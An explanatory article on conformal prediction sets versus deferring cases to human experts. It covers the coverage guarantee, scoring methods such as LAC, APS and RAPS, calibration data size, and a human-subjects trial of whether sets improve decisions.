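# Conformal prediction sets as an alternative to deferring cases to people

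## Passing a case on or offering a set of possible answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a classifier's output into a list of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. Computer scientists began developing it in the late 1990s to attach a measure of confidence to predictions. Since 2022, researchers have also studied it as a decision aid for people, who receive the list and give the final answer. This use is an alternative to deferral, an older arrangement in which a model answers some cases alone and a person answers the rest without help.

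A classifier is a model that assigns each case one label from a fixed list, such as a list of diagnoses. For each case, it gives every label a predicted probability, which is an estimate between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) point out that modern neural networks do not produce trustworthy probabilities on their own, so labels with a predicted probability of 0.8 may be right much less than 80% of the time.

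### One patient, ten diagnoses

Suppose a patient arrives with a cough and shortness of breath, and a classifier knows ten diagnoses. It gives pneumonia 0.46, bronchitis 0.27, heart failure 0.14 and pulmonary embolism 0.05, and the other six diagnoses share the remaining 0.08. (These numbers, like all the numbers about this patient below, are invented for illustration.)

A system with deferral has a classifier and a "rejector", which decides for each case whether the classifier or the person answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the two together, counting one error whenever the chosen party is wrong. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the rule that minimises the expected number of these errors, which is to defer when the person's probability of being right on the case is at least as high as the probability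 of the most likely label. If doctors get 60% of cases like this one right, the patient goes to the doctor, because the most likely label, pneumonia, has a probability of only 0.46. If that probability were 0.80, the system would answer "pneumonia" without consulting a doctor.

The rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a working system has only estimates. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) explains that developers need examples of a person's past answers to estimate that person's side of the comparison. The person may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as how the patient looked on walking in, and so may do better than even the best possible classifier.

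In the standard design, the doctor receives only the case. The doctor has to consider all ten diagnoses again, without knowing that the classifier had put 0.87 of its probability on three of them. Some newer variants pass on more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that picks both an expert and extra information to send with the case.

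The alternative to deferring a case is to give the person a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set. For example, a system might list every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 0.10, leaving the doctor to choose among pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure. The size of the set depends on the case. If pneumonia has a predicted probability of 0.95, the set contains only that label and is called a singleton, while a less clear case might produce a set of six.

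### Coverage, and two ways to use a set

The coverage of a set-building method is the probability that the set contains the true answer. In symbols, if x is the case, y its true label and C(x) the set, the requirement is

P[y ∈ C(x)] ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the miss rate that the user is willing to accept. With α = 0.10, about 900 of 1,000 patients should get a set that includes their true diagnosis. Conformal prediction meets this requirement by computing the threshold for entry from labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. The probability is an average over patients, and says nothing definite about the one with the cough.

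Prediction sets have to be judged on size as well as coverage, because a method can reach 100% coverage by listing all ten diagnoses for every patient. *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (2022) observes that such a set carries no useful information.

The simplest way to build sets is the top-k list, which contains the k labels with the highest predicted probabilities, with the same k for every case. The user cannot choose the miss rate beforehand, because it depends on k, and the length of the list does not reflect the model's confidence. Cresswell and colleagues compared top-k lists with conformal sets on photographs of 20 kinds of everyday object, using CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model from 2021. The top-3 lists contained the true label for 95.0% of the test images. Conformal sets calibrated to the same miss rate contained it for 94.1%, with an average of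 1.68 labels instead of 3. For ten categories of emotion in Reddit comments, where the model (a version of RoBERTa) was much less accurate, the average conformal set had 2.49 labels. Conformal sets are shorter because, in easy cases, they leave out the unlikely labels that a top-k list includes to reach its fixed length.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) distinguishes a strict and a lenient version of the same system. In the strict version, the person must choose a label from the prediction set. The lenient version encourages them to do so but lets them choose a label outside it.

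The difference matters most when the set omits the right answer. If the patient has a pulmonary embolism, which the set of three omits, the doctor is certain to be wrong under strict use, however skilled. Overall accuracy under strict use is the coverage multiplied by the person's accuracy on cases where the set contains the truth, so 95% coverage and 96% accuracy on those cases give about 91%. Under lenient use, the doctor can still diagnose the embolism, but can also reject a correct set and choose a wrong answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez favour strict use partly because it lets the designer control the rate of forced errors. Good results under lenient use depend on the person learning when to ignore the set.

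The word "coverage" has a different meaning in work on deferral than in work on conformal prediction. In research on selective classification, where a model may abstain, coverage is the share of cases that the model answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the word that way, and so does *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which computes it as the number of cases above a confidence threshold divided by the number of all cases. A coverage of 90% can therefore mean that nine prediction sets in ten contain the truth, or that the model answers nine cases in ten, regardless of how often it is right.

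### A range between automation and deferral

Under strict use, where the doctor must choose from the set, the size of the set determines how much is left to decide. If the set contains one label, that label becomes the answer, as if the model had worked alone. If it contains all ten labels, it rules nothing out, so the doctor is in the same position as under deferral, provided the list comes without a ranking or probabilities, which would be a hint. A set of intermediate size rules out some labels and leaves the doctor to choose among the rest.

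| Labels in the set | Effect for the person under strict use |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Automation: the model's label is the answer |
| 2 to 9 | The person chooses among the labels that remain |
| 10 | Deferral: the person chooses as if alone |
| 0 | No valid choice, so the designer needs a fallback |

A prediction set can be empty. With an entry threshold of 0.50, the patient with the cough would get an empty set, since even pneumonia reaches only 0.46. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that an empty set cannot contain the true label, so the system can let the person choose from the full list, which defers the case to them. Karlsson and Hössjer (2022), in *Classification Under Partial Reject Options*, read an empty set as a sign of an outlier or of faulty data.

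Karlsson and Hössjer also connect the two designs mathematically. They give each possible set a reward of 1 if it contains the true label and 0 if it does not, minus a penalty that depends on the set's size. The best set is the one with the highest expected reward, and different penalties produce different systems.

With a penalty of 0.10 for every label after the first, the best set contains the most probable label and every other label with a probability of at least 0.10. For the patient above, pneumonia alone has an expected reward of 0.46. Adding bronchitis and heart failure raises the chance of including the truth to 0.87 but brings a penalty of 0.20, which leaves 0.67. A fourth label would raise the chance by 0.05 and the penalty by 0.10, so the best set has three labels. If the penalty applies to the first label too, the rule becomes a plain probability threshold, and Karlsson and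 Hössjer show that conformal prediction with these probabilities as its score is a special case of their scheme.

If the penalty is instead 0 for a single label, 1 (the whole reward) for any set of two to nine labels, and 0.40 for the full list, intermediate sets are never worth choosing. The full list always contains the correct label, so it earns 0.60, which beats the 0.46 for pneumonia alone. The system therefore chooses the full list, which amounts to declining to classify the case. Statisticians have long called this the "reject option", and when the value of a full list is set to the doctor's 60% accuracy, it gives the same decision as the deferral rule. Deferral can therefore be seen as a set-based system whose penalty rules out every set between one label and all of them. The correspondence is a bit loose, because the reject option gives every full list the same value, while a learned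 deferral rule estimates the person's accuracy case by case.

The survey *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats classifiers with a reject option as a special case of classifiers that output sets. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) calls the two "fundamentally different frameworks" because they control different quantities. The designer of a prediction set fixes how often it may omit the true answer and accepts whatever set sizes result, while the designer of a reject option fixes the penalty for refusing to answer and accepts whatever error rate results. Both positions seem right insofar as the first concerns the possible outputs and the second concerns what the designer sets.

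In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) say there may be classifiers, data and scores for which the best conformal predictor only ever recommends a single label or the entire list. It would then be the same as the best policy for allocating cases between model and person. They do not work out how often this happens.

A conformal predictor probably produces only singletons and full lists when the data are rather special. The usual kind applies one probability threshold to all cases. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, either exactly one label or all ten would have to clear 0.05 in every case. The patient with the cough falls between these extremes, and many real patients probably do too.

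Deferral can also take account of the person's ability on the case at hand, which an ordinary conformal set ignores because its threshold applies only to the model's probabilities. For example, a model might label a rare condition "bronchitis" with a probability of 0.92, while a specialist recognises the condition 97% of the time. A deferral rule with good estimates would send this case to the specialist. A set-based system with a threshold of 0.10 would offer only "bronchitis", and under strict use the specialist could not choose another diagnosis. The set does, however, give the person the model's information about the case, which ordinary deferral discards.

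### What each design asks of the person

With deferral, a person handles only some of the cases. With prediction sets, as Straitouri and colleagues describe their system, the model helps the person with each case, so the person normally sees all of them. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and its deferral rule passes 300 to the doctor, who makes each diagnosis from ten options. With prediction sets, the doctor makes 1,000 diagnoses, most of them from shorter lists. If 450 of the sets are singletons and use is strict, meaning the doctor must choose from the set, the clinic could skip the doctor for those 450 without changing any answers, but the doctor would still have 550 diagnoses to make. Under lenient use, the clinic could not skip the doctor for the singletons, because the doctor might have overruled them.

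Sending every case to a person is a more serious drawback when experts have little time. Limited human capacity is a problem for deferral too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which concerns answers from language models, treats the penalty for deferring a case as varying with the state of the system, since experts can handle only a limited number of cases. A design that sends them every case starts at a disadvantage under these limits, but the disadvantage largely disappears in a hospital where a doctor must sign off on every diagnosis anyway.

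The designs also differ in the judgement they require. When a system recommends a single label, the person has to decide when to trust it. Straitouri and colleagues developed strict prediction sets to remove that burden. Deferral also removes it, because the person never sees a recommendation. With lenient sets, the person again has to decide when to trust the system.

### Where the two ideas came from

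Deferral and prediction sets both have roots in the reject option, which statisticians usually trace to work by C. K. Chow that culminated in a 1970 paper. Deferral sends the rejected cases to a person, and it became a separate research topic around 2018. For prediction sets, Chzhen and colleagues point to work from 1996 on penalising the size of a set, under the name "class-selective rejection".

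Conformal prediction began separately, in the same years. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998, online copy 2013), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to give both a prediction and a measure of the evidence for it. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the split version, which sets labelled cases aside for calibration, followed in 2002 and the first book in 2005. Glenn Shafer, who co-wrote the 2005 book, coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

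For most of that history, researchers paid little attention to what a person would do with the sets. Two papers took up the question at almost the same time in 2022. Straitouri and colleagues required people to answer from within the set and searched for the miss rate that would make them most accurate. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, let people answer outside the set and kept the miss rate fixed. To avoid very long sets, they deferred some cases to the person without showing a set.

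Neither paper settled whether ordinary sets help people decide. Straitouri and colleagues simulated their "experts", using records of people labelling small photographs unaided and a statistical model of choice to estimate how such people would pick from a set. Babbar and colleagues recruited participants, but they selected some of the images by hand, including images for which the model's top label was wrong but the set contained the correct one. Cresswell and colleagues object that the coverage guarantee does not hold for images chosen in this way.

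## Building sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate

Cresswell and colleagues found that Babbar and colleagues' hand-picked images lacked the coverage guarantee. That guarantee comes from a short calculation. Split conformal prediction, the most common form of the method, has five steps.

### The procedure

1. Set aside n labelled cases, the calibration data, that played no part in training the classifier.
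2. Choose a score, which is a number that is high when a label fits a case badly according to the classifier. The simplest is one minus the label's predicted probability, so a diagnosis with a probability of 0.70 scores 0.30.
3. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n cases, and sort these scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take as the threshold the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
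5. For a new case, score every possible label and put into the set each label that scores at or below the threshold.

In an invented example, a hospital wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.10, and has 19 calibration patients. The sorted scores of their true diagnoses are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.59, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.95. Since k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.83. The set therefore includes every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 0.17.

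| Patient | Highest predicted probabilities | Prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Pneumonia 0.90, bronchitis 0.06 | Pneumonia |
| B (the patient with the cough) | Pneumonia 0.46, bronchitis 0.27, heart failure 0.14 | Pneumonia, bronchitis |
| C | Asthma 0.30, bronchitis 0.25, pneumonia 0.20, heart failure 0.18 | All four |
| D | Asthma 0.16, bronchitis 0.14, pneumonia 0.13, heart failure 0.12 | Empty |

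Patient B's set had three diagnoses in the earlier example because the threshold there was an uncalibrated 0.10. No patient at this hospital can have more than five diagnoses in their set, since six probabilities of 0.17 add up to more than 1.

Changing the miss rate α moves the threshold along the same list of scores. At α = 0.20 the threshold is the 16th score, 0.66, and patient B's set shrinks to pneumonia alone. At α = 0.05 it is the 19th score, 0.95, and the set grows to four diagnoses, including pulmonary embolism, which has a probability of 0.05. Below α = 0.05 the formula gives the 20th score, but there are only 19, so the threshold is treated as infinite and every patient's set includes every diagnosis. With a 99% target, the sets can't rule anything out unless there are at least 99 calibration cases.

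### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Their order therefore doesn't distinguish the new case from the others. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that cases drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive are exchangeable too, although they are not independent.

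Let S be the score of the new case's true label. S is defined even though the label is not yet known, and the set contains the label exactly when S is at or below the threshold. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

- Put S and the n calibration scores in order. By exchangeability, S is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions.
- S is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the first k positions.
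- The probability of that is k/(n + 1).
- Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

For the hospital, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

The n + 1 in the formula counts the new patient along with the n calibration cases, and leaving out the 1 can push coverage well below the target when n is small. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula takes the tenth smallest score, which gives a coverage of 10/11, about 91%, for a new case. Using n instead would take the ninth smallest score, which leaves one calibration case in ten outside but covers a new case only 9/11 of the time, about 82%.

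*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also presents the procedure as a statistical test of each label. The test measures how unusual the new case would be among the calibration cases if the label were true. It counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the label's score, adds one for the new case, and divides by n + 1. For patient B, bronchitis scores 0.73, and three of the 19 calibration scores are at least that high, which gives 4/20 = 0.20. Heart failure scores 0.86, and one calibration score is at least that high, which gives 2/20 = 0.10. The set keeps the labels whose result is above α, so it keeps bronchitis and drops heart failure, as before.

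The proof does not require the classifier to be accurate. If the classifier is poor, true labels get high scores during calibration, the threshold rises and the sets grow. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues saw this with ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020). Its top label was right 78% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but only 67% of the time on a newer collection, ImageNet-V2. After they recalibrated on the newer photographs, coverage was again 90%, but their preferred method's average set had grown from 2.1 labels to 5.7. Even scores that are pure noise give valid sets, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Those sets are random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage.

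The proof requires the developers to fix the classifier and the score without looking at the calibration cases. A classifier that had trained on those patients would give their true diagnoses unusually high probabilities, and the threshold would be too low for new patients. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a developer who has two models and keeps whichever makes smaller errors on the calibration data. The 1 − α guarantee no longer applies to that developer's sets, even though the data are exchangeable. The guarantee also no longer applies if exchangeability fails, which happens if someone picks the new cases by hand or the hospital's patients change after calibration.

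Because the guarantee is an average over all cases (marginal coverage), coverage for one group of patients can be well below the target.

### Ties between scores

The proof assumed that no two scores are equal. If scores can tie, coverage is still at least 1 − α when the set admits every label that scores at or below the threshold, because ties at the threshold can only add labels. Some papers, including the one by Cresswell and colleagues, use a strict inequality and admit only labels that score below the threshold. This doesn't change coverage when scores vary continuously, because ties then have probability zero.

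Real classifiers sometimes produce ties, for example when the software rounds its probabilities. Suppose the true diagnosis scores below 0.83 for 80% of patients, exactly 0.83 for 15% and above 0.83 for 5%. With plenty of calibration data and a 90% target, the threshold will almost certainly be 0.83. Sets that include labels scoring exactly 0.83 then contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients, while sets that exclude those labels contain it for only 80%, below the guaranteed 90%.

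The 95% in this example also exceeds the upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which holds only when no scores are tied. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a general version that adds the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Developers can eliminate ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests.

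### Empty sets

Patient D's set is empty because the classifier spread its probability so thinly that no diagnosis reached 0.17. An empty set can also come from a very accurate classifier. Suppose the classifier's top label is right for 97% of patients and the target coverage is 90%. Giving every patient only the top label would cover 97%, so some patients must get empty sets to bring coverage down to about 90%. The entry threshold might then be 0.85, and a patient whose top diagnosis has a probability of 0.80 would get an empty set, although the classifier is probably right about that patient. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a perfect model with the same coverage for every image returns the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

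Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest showing the full list when a set is empty, which can only raise coverage. If 4% of patients get empty sets and the sets miss the true diagnosis for 10% of patients overall, showing the full list for that 4% reduces the misses to 6%. The developer could instead show the single most probable label.

The better replacement probably depends on the classifier's top probability. Showing the top label is reasonable for the patient at 0.80. It would be a bad idea for patient D, because a set containing only "asthma" would look like a confident answer when the classifier gave asthma a probability of only 0.16, and a doctor who had to answer from the set would have to choose it. Showing the full list, or a notice that the system has no suggestion, is safer for patient D. The developer should choose the rule before the system goes into use and count how often it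 applies.

### How much calibration data to collect

The probability in the guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration cases and the new case. A hospital, however, calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients. If its 19 calibration patients happened to be easy cases, the threshold is too low and coverage stays below 90% until somebody recalibrates. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes realised coverage as "one draw" from a distribution, and the guarantee fixes only the mean of that distribution.

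Vovk (2012) was the first to give the exact form of this distribution, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The derivation replaces each calibration score with the share of all patients whose true diagnosis scores at or below it. If the cases are independent draws from one population and the scores have no ties, these shares behave like n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, and its coverage is, by definition, its share. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of the n random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) states the result under the same two conditions. Independence is a stronger requirement than exchangeability, which was enough for the result about average coverage.

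For the hospital, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.065. True coverage has a 42% chance of being below 90%, about a 20% chance of being below 85%, and an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999 calibration cases, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.0095. Coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%, which is why *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

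When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the variance of the coverage is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many cases. For 90% coverage, a standard deviation of two percentage points needs about 220 cases, one point needs about 900, and half a point about 3,600. Stricter targets need more data than these figures suggest because the standard deviation must be small relative to the miss rate. At a 99% target with 999 cases, the standard deviation is 0.31 points, nearly a third of the 1% miss rate, so the real miss rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

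A hospital that cannot get more data can raise its average coverage to 95% by using the largest of its 19 scores as the threshold. The chance that coverage falls below 90% then drops from 42% to about 14%. The sets get longer, however, because the entry threshold falls from 0.17 to 0.05, and patient B gets four diagnoses instead of two. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also studies how coverage varies more when calibration data are scarce.

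Split conformal prediction sets aside some labelled cases for calibration, so they can't be used to train the classifier. An older version of the method, full conformal prediction, uses every case for both purposes. It adds the new case to the data with a guessed label, retrains the model, and repeats this for every possible label. With ten diagnoses and 1,000 new patients, that would mean 10,000 rounds of training, so most people use the split version. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) addresses the full version for image classifiers.

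Checking coverage also takes labelled data, and a finite test set adds noise to the measurement. Suppose the target is 90% and there are 999 calibration cases and 100 test cases. By the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, measured coverage then has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, so a result of 86% is within ordinary variation. With 1,000 test cases the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points, and a result of 86% would be a reason to suspect an error in the code.

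### Three ways to score a label

The guarantee holds for any score, so the choice of score mainly affects how large the sets are and which cases get the large ones. Three scores are common in work on classification.

The example uses LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier), which scores each label as one minus its predicted probability. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* introduced the method. If the predicted probabilities are correct, no method with the same coverage produces smaller sets on average.

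*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS). To score a label, APS ranks all the labels from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it reaches that label. In an uncertain case the total rises slowly, so more labels fit under the threshold.

RAPS, for "regularized adaptive prediction sets", is the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced. It adds a penalty to the APS score for every position that a label ranks below a chosen cut-off:

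RAPS score = APS score + λ × max(0, rank − r),

where r is the cut-off and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The table applies all three scores to patient B, with r = 2 and λ = 0.05 for RAPS. Each score needs its own calibration, and the thresholds for APS and RAPS are invented, like the other numbers in the example.

| Diagnosis | Probability | LAC score | APS score | RAPS score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
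| Pneumonia | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Bronchitis | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Heart failure | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Fifth diagnosis | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Sixth diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| **Threshold** | | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| **Labels in the set** | | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The penalty in RAPS raises the threshold as well as the scores of unlikely labels. But most true labels in the calibration data rank first or second and carry no penalty, so the threshold rises less than those scores do, and the set gets smaller.

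APS in this plain form can return an empty set when the classifier is very confident. If pneumonia had a probability of 0.97, its running total would already exceed the threshold of 0.96, and the set would contain no labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* avoids this by also including the label at which the total reaches the threshold. Every set then has at least one label, and patient B's set has six labels instead of five.

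The original APS handles jumps in the running total by counting only a random fraction of the label's own probability, drawn afresh for each case. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an image for which k labels would give 91% coverage and k − 1 labels would give 89%. Choosing between the two sizes at random gives exactly 90%. The random step changes a set by at most one label, and users can turn it off if they accept slightly higher coverage. Turning it off seems sensible when a person will read the sets, since two identical patients could otherwise get different ones.

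### How the scores compare on real images

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the scores on ImageNet using nine image classifiers. They repeated each test 100 times, with 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for evaluation. With ResNet-152 at 90% coverage, the average set had 1.76 labels under LAC, 2.09 under RAPS and 10.4 under APS. A list of the same length for every image needed 2.64 labels to reach 90%. LAC gave the smallest sets and APS the largest with all nine classifiers. With Inception, the average set had 4.06 labels under LAC and 88.8 under APS.

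APS does so badly here because it relies on the classifier's smallest probabilities. Among 1,000 categories, hundreds have probabilities close to zero, and their order is mostly random. When the true label of a calibration image is far down this tail, its running total is close to 1. A few such images raise the threshold enough that the sets for other images must also include many labels from the tail. RAPS penalizes the inclusion of labels that far down the ranking. With r = 5, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 cut the average set for ResNet-152 from 11.2 labels to 3.9.

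The average set size doesn't show how results differ for difficult images. The next table groups 20,000 images by how highly ResNet-152 ranked the true label and gives the coverage and average set size for each group. RAPS uses r = 5 and λ = 0.01 here, a lighter penalty than the one that produced the average of 2.09.

| Rank of the true label | Images | LAC | RAPS | APS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
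| 1 | 15,668 | 100%, 1.5 labels | 96%, 2.5 labels | 95%, 5.2 labels |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 81%, 2.6 | 80%, 6.0 | 78%, 15.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 23%, 3.0 | 70%, 9.7 | 68%, 31.7 |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 0%, 2.9 | 60%, 11.6 | 63%, 41.0 |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 0%, 2.7 | 26%, 14.7 | 55%, 57.8 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 0%, 2.4 | 0%, 19.1 | 23%, 96.7 |

LAC's sets are short because they cover nearly all the easy images but miss the hard ones. When the classifier ranked the true label seventh or lower, the LAC set never contained it and averaged fewer than three labels, so its length gave the person little warning. Grouping images by the true label's rank is somewhat unfair to LAC, because no method can include the seventh-ranked label in a set of three. But the pattern matters for a decision aid, because a person can contribute most on the images where the classifier does worst.

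Angelopoulos and colleagues also checked whether sets of different lengths were equally reliable, since a person can see a set's length and may act on it. They grouped the sets by length and found the group whose coverage was furthest from 90%. For ResNet-152, the gap was 15.6 percentage points under LAC, 6.7 under APS, and 3.9 under a version of RAPS tuned to keep this gap small. But with a heavy penalty (λ = 0.1), RAPS sets of seven to ten labels contained the true label only 71% of the time, so a person told to expect 90% coverage would have trusted them too much.

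If k is the length of the shortest fixed-length list that reaches the target on the calibration data, RAPS with λ = 1 and r no greater than k also has the advantage of never returning a set longer than k, and it keeps its guarantee. APS lacks this property, as its 10.4 labels against 2.64 show. But RAPS requires somebody to choose r and λ. This choice needs its own data, for the same reason that the choice between two models did, and Angelopoulos and colleagues found about 1,000 labelled images to be enough.

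RAPS with a light penalty looks like a good default when there are many labels and a person will read the sets. Cresswell and colleagues used RAPS for the sets they showed to people. LAC is simpler, has nothing to tune, and is hard to beat on set size if the hard cases matter no more than the rest. The classifiers in these comparisons are from the 2010s, so the exact set sizes are out of date. The weakness of APS comes from many labels having tiny, unreliable probabilities, so it should matter much less with ten diagnoses than with 1,000 categories.

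### Newer work on shorter and steadier sets

Later scores build on the approach of RAPS. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes a 2024 refinement called SAPS, which aims to reduce the effect of unreliable probabilities in the tail. Many scores now exist, but Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, reports a lack of studies on how well they work and introduces a new way of evaluating set sizes to compare them.

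Keeping set sizes stable is a separate goal from keeping sets small. At the hospital, a different group of 19 patients could easily have put the 18th score at 0.95 instead of 0.83, and patient B's set would then have contained four diagnoses instead of two for no medical reason. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) measures stability by how much the expected set size varies from one calibration sample to another. Instability is worse for localised methods, which give most weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. These methods adapt better to each case, but each threshold depends on only a few calibration cases.

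Developers can also train the classifier itself to produce short sets, which is the approach of *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025). Training makes many small adjustments that each reduce some measure of error, and the number of labels in a set is a poor measure because it changes only in whole steps. ConfTr, an earlier method (2021), solved this by counting labels near the threshold as fractions. At the hospital's threshold of 0.83, heart failure scores 0.86 and is just outside patient B's set. With a smoothing setting of 0.1, it would count as 0.43 of a label, so an adjustment that slightly lowered its probability would reduce the measured size of the set. Such training does not endanger coverage as long as the developers calibrate afterwards on cases the classifier has never seen.

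## Whether sets improve people's decisions, and how to test it

A prediction set can contain the true answer and still fail to help. The person may overlook the right label, reject a correct set, or take so long over the list that working unaided would have been better. Researchers have to compare how people decide with and without the sets to find out how often this happens. Such experiments are recent, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that there is still no clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing a model's uncertainty.

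### A trial with three tasks and three kinds of help

Cresswell and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2024. They preregistered it, which means that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Their participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and needed only fluent English. Each person did one of three tasks:

- **Objects.** Name the everyday object in a photograph taken from a deliberately awkward angle, choosing from 20 labels. The photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds. The classifier was CLIP ViT-L/14.
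- **Emotions.** Choose the emotion in a Reddit comment from 10 labels. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa-Base.
- **Names.** Decide what a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company, a politician or a body of water, choosing from 20 labels. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa-Large.

The experiment randomly assigned 450 people to groups of 50. For each task, one group worked without help, one saw a top-3 list and one saw a conformal set. Everyone practised on 20 examples and then judged 100 photographs or 50 texts, drawn at random from the test data. They learned the correct answer after each one and earned a bonus for accuracy. People with a list or a set also saw its coverage, but not the model's ranking or probabilities, and they could choose a label outside the list or set.

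A fair comparison needs top-3 lists and conformal sets that contain the true label equally often. Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the top-3 list missed the true label in the calibration data, then set the conformal sets' miss rate α to that figure. It was 6.5% for objects, 8.5% for emotions and 2.1% for names. On the test data, the two methods' coverage differed slightly. For emotions, the lists contained the true label 94.4% of the time and the sets 91.8%. This put the sets at a small disadvantage, so higher coverage cannot explain their better results.

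The table gives each difference in accuracy as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two arms' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual people's accuracy. For emotions, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time and people with top-3 lists 55.4%. Individual scores had a standard deviation of just under 9 percentage points, so d is 3.7 divided by about 9, or 0.4. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of help were equally good.

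| Comparison of accuracy | Objects | Emotions | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-3 list over no help | d = 0.3, p = 0.1 | d = 0.8, p < 0.0001 | d = 0.6, p = 0.003 |
| Conformal set over no help | d = 0.8, p < 0.0001 | d = 1.0, p < 0.0001 | d = 1.0, p < 0.0001 |
| Conformal set over top-3 list | d = 0.5, p = 0.01 | d = 0.4, p = 0.02 | d = 0.7, p = 0.0008 |

Conformal sets beat both alternatives on all three tasks. The tasks used different people, so the p-values from the three comparisons between sets and lists can be combined with Fisher's method for independent tests, which gives about 0.00002. Taken alone, the result for emotions would probably miss the stricter threshold of about 0.017, which is 0.05 divided by three to account for the three comparisons.

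The trial departed from its preregistration in two ways. Cresswell and colleagues used t-tests instead of the planned analysis of variance, and they replaced a collection of tweets with the Wikipedia sentences after finding that many of the tweets were not in English. Neither change seems likely to have produced such a consistent pattern.

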